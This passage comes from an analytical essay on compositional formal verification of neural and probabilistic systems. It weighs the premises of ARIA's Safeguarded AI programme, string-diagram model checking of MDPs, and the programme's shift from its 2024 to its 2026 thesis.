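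A simple calculation supports the third premise. A network with 40 ReLUs has 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, on-off patterns. Cutting it into two pieces with 20 ReLUs each leaves about a million patterns per piece.

But the calculation leaves out the search for a suitable middle condition, and every failed attempt requires more computation. For a system with many components, an engineer needs a contract for each one, and changing one contract can invalidate the proofs for neighbouring components.

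Formal verification has a mixed record in ordinary software. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites seL4, a small, formally verified operating-system core. Verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that carries people. But the effort of writing proofs has historically scaled poorly with system size.

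Ammann expects AI to change this. AI agents would search for specifications, certificates and proofs, while a small trusted program checks the results. The agents would not have to be trustworthy, because the checker rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. Ammann describes neural certificates, such as learned Lyapunov functions, as far easier to check than to find.

Checking a list of multipliers for linear inequalities takes little computation, but checking a neural Lyapunov function is itself a neural network verification problem. A learned certificate takes little computation to check only if it comes with a detailed proof that it meets its conditions or has a form that makes those conditions easy to test.

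Better AI would also make it easier to find a proof for the whole system, so better AI alone is not a reason to divide the problem. The lasting advantage of dividing it is that proofs can be reused, as with the car's retrained network and the trucks in a platoon. The premise is therefore strongest for systems with parts that repeat or change often, and weakest for a single network verified once.

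### A small loss at every joint

As the running example shows, box bounds can lose precision where two components meet unless the middle condition keeps the important relationships between variables. The car's specification does this by limiting c + 2s₁ − s rather than the command c alone. In a deep network, a condition with the same effect may have to relate thousands of neurons.

Probabilistic guarantees also weaken as parts are combined. If a system has 100 parts, any of which can cause a violation, the simplest bound adds their failure probabilities. To keep the total at or below one in 10,000, the parts' average failure probability must be no more than one in a million. The bounds that CLAPS proved for its learned policies are very far from this standard.

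Redundancy can make a system more reliable than its parts. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two detectors each miss one object in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss only one in a million. But fog might blind a camera and a laser scanner at the same time, in which case their failures are not independent and the combined rate could be as high as one in 1,000. To claim the lower rate, an engineer has to prove independence, which is a property of the two detectors together.

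Compositional verification doesn't have to lose much precision if designers choose the boundaries between components with verification in mind. They don't have that choice with a network trained only for accuracy.

### What would category theory add?

Even if the first four premises hold, they do not show that anyone needs category theory, since CoVeNN, Vehicle and KeYmaera X were developed without it.

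Supporters reply that category theory lets different kinds of model work together. A power grid may need differential equations for its generators, probabilities for the weather and a neural network for its controller. Each kind of model has its own tools. Translating directly between every pair of ten modelling languages would require 45 two-way translators, but only ten would be needed if each language were translated to and from a common one. Ammann wants a foundation that can play the role the relational model of 1970 played for databases, with AI agents as its main users.

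The mathematician John Baez chose not to join the programme, although it uses some of his work. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, Baez (2025) similarly explains the choice of mathematics by saying that software based on general abstract mathematics is more flexible and easier to verify. In a comment on that post, Matteo Capucci, who works on the programme, describes its aim as next-generation control theory. He says that much of the category theorists' work combines things that already exist, and that most of the innovation is in doing it all at once.

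Capucci and Myers's certified wiring diagrams are an example of such a common theory, but they have no practical implementation yet. The best measured evidence for the fifth premise comes from outside the programme and does not involve neural networks.

### String diagrams of Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, a decision-maker chooses an action in each state, and the action determines the probabilities of the next state. Actions can also have rewards or costs. A rule for choosing actions is called a scheduler, and a typical verification problem is to find the best expected reward or cost that any scheduler can achieve.

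Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs*, give each process entrances and exits, so the exits of one can lead to the entrances of another. Their diagrams can join processes in sequence, place them side by side and include loops. Their program analyses each component separately, then combines the results.

Suppose a robot crosses a room with two exits and can take either of two routes:

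| Route | Chance of exit 1 | Chance of exit 2 | Cost in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Long | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Let the expected cost of the rest of the journey be 5 from exit 1 and 10 from exit 2. The short route then costs 1 + 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 10 = 7, and the long route costs 3 + 5 = 8. If the cost from exit 2 is 25 instead, the short route costs 10 and the long route still costs 8.

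The best choice in the room thus depends on what lies beyond it, so the room's summary has to contain the exit probabilities and the cost of every scheduler that could turn out to be best. A single number, such as the room's lowest cost, is not enough to find the best journey. With the full summary, the program can combine the room with any other component without analyzing the room again.

The map from processes to summaries preserves composition exactly because the summaries keep everything that the rest of the system could need. It is therefore a functor and not merely an oplax one. However, keeping this much information makes the summaries large. A component with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million schedulers that always take the same action in the same state.

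Loops are harder because a robot may enter the same room many times. If it returns with probability ½ after each visit, for example, it makes two visits on average. Watanabe and colleagues first treat diagrams in which everything moves in one direction, then use a general categorical construction to add movement in the other. Category theory helps here because the construction supplies the rules for two-way diagrams and the proof that they are consistent.

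The experiments showed performance advantages for the compositional method, which are easiest to explain when parts repeat. A building with 1,000 identical rooms of 1,000 states each has a million states, but the program has to analyse only one room and can reuse its summary for the other 999. If the rooms are all different and have many exits, the saving can disappear.

Two papers from 2024 address the size of the summaries. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* replaces the full list of schedulers with guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the best trade-offs between exits. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* analyses components only as the calculation for the whole system requires them, and stores the results for later queries.

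This supports the fifth premise, but only to a limited extent. The experiments compare a method that divides the system into parts with methods that do not, so they measure the benefit of composition rather than of category theory. Someone could write the same program using only linear algebra. Category theory contributes a specification of what a summary must contain and a proof that combining summaries is correct for every diagram.

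The method also needs a list of states and exact probabilities, which a trained network does not provide. It could help with a neural controller if someone first proved bounds on the network's behaviour in each component. The program would then have to combine bounds instead of exact values, which could make the result looser again.

### ARIA's bet on categorical foundations

In a 2024 thesis, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that allows another AI to act only within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts write world models and specifications. Other models would search for proofs that a neural controller meets the specifications, and a verified program would check each proof before the controller was used. The aim was to demonstrate this in at least one field, such as balancing electricity grids or managing supply chains.

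The thesis also had a political aim. If researchers agreed that the method was feasible within 15 years and could deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI, the leading developers might have an incentive to adopt it together.

The programme turned to category theory for its modelling language. Dalrymple wanted one language that could describe systems with finite or continuous states, represent several kinds of uncertainty, and compose models flexibly. ARIA funded many separate teams to work on the theory. Baez's list in *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) includes a project by Fabio Zanasi on complete rules for string diagrams of probabilistic processes and one by Ohad Kammar on a calculus for the programme's models.

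By November 2025, the plan was narrower. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), Baez reports that all but a few of these teams had been cut off from the main project and could now work on whatever they wanted. Myers had been supposed to integrate all their formalisms, which Baez calls a huge job. Three parts remained:

- a "categorical core", software for programming with concepts from category theory
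- the double operadic theory of systems, the framework of Libkind and Myers
- example applications, including one based on Petri nets, which are diagrams of tokens moving between places

Baez was an outside observer and apologises for any errors. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists Kammar's project as closed, which fits his account but does not show why the project ended.

The machine-learning track ended in the same month. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the abilities the track was meant to develop. A dedicated team therefore seemed much less valuable, and the programme would probably have selected none of the applicants. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

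The revised thesis makes these changes explicit:

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | A separate track to train verifiable controllers | No separate track; its £18 million goes to tools |
| Gatekeepers | A route to global consensus on safe use | Timely international consensus is less likely, so the focus is on making society more resilient |
| First applications | Physical systems, such as power grids | Cybersecurity |
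| Modelling language | A compositional theory of dynamical systems | "Categorical and diagrammatic foundations" |

As the last row shows, the main thing that hasn't changed is that Ammann still calls the categorical foundations a bet. The thesis gives a reason for the bet but doesn't compare it with other approaches. The reason is that graphs, Petri nets, electronic circuits and string diagrams are all collections of objects related by rules, so a single categorical language might be able to represent them all. This shows that the language could be general, but not that proofs in it will be shorter or easier to find.

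Cybersecurity fits the first two premises well. Programs have explicit interfaces, where engineers can often state what an attacker must not be able to do. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure. ARIA later opened a £20 million call for AI-assisted formal methods in cybersecurity, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. Success would be valuable, but it would be evidence about software, not neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds broadly welcomes such tools but does not accept them as a substitute for work on AI safety.

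Some early tools exist. Ink & Switch hosts a notebook for the programme that uses an extended kind of Petri net to model an industrial gas supply chain, a truck fleet and a semiconductor factory. It also introduces alifib, an experimental proof assistant in which programs are diagrams. Dalrymple describes another tool, Kolm, as a database that checks proofs while many AI agents work on them. But in the interview, Dalrymple said the world modelling was "all theory for now" and expected useful tools at the end of 2027, when the programme is due to finish.

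A long account of the theory was due first. Baez reported that Myers, Libkind, Capucci, Jason Brown and others would write about 300 pages by September 2026. Dalrymple also gave September as the publication date, but the account does not seem to have appeared by early December. Parts of the mathematics have come out separately. For example, *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), a July paper with Myers as second author, describes more generally how collections of systems depend on their interfaces and wirings, but it does not verify any system.
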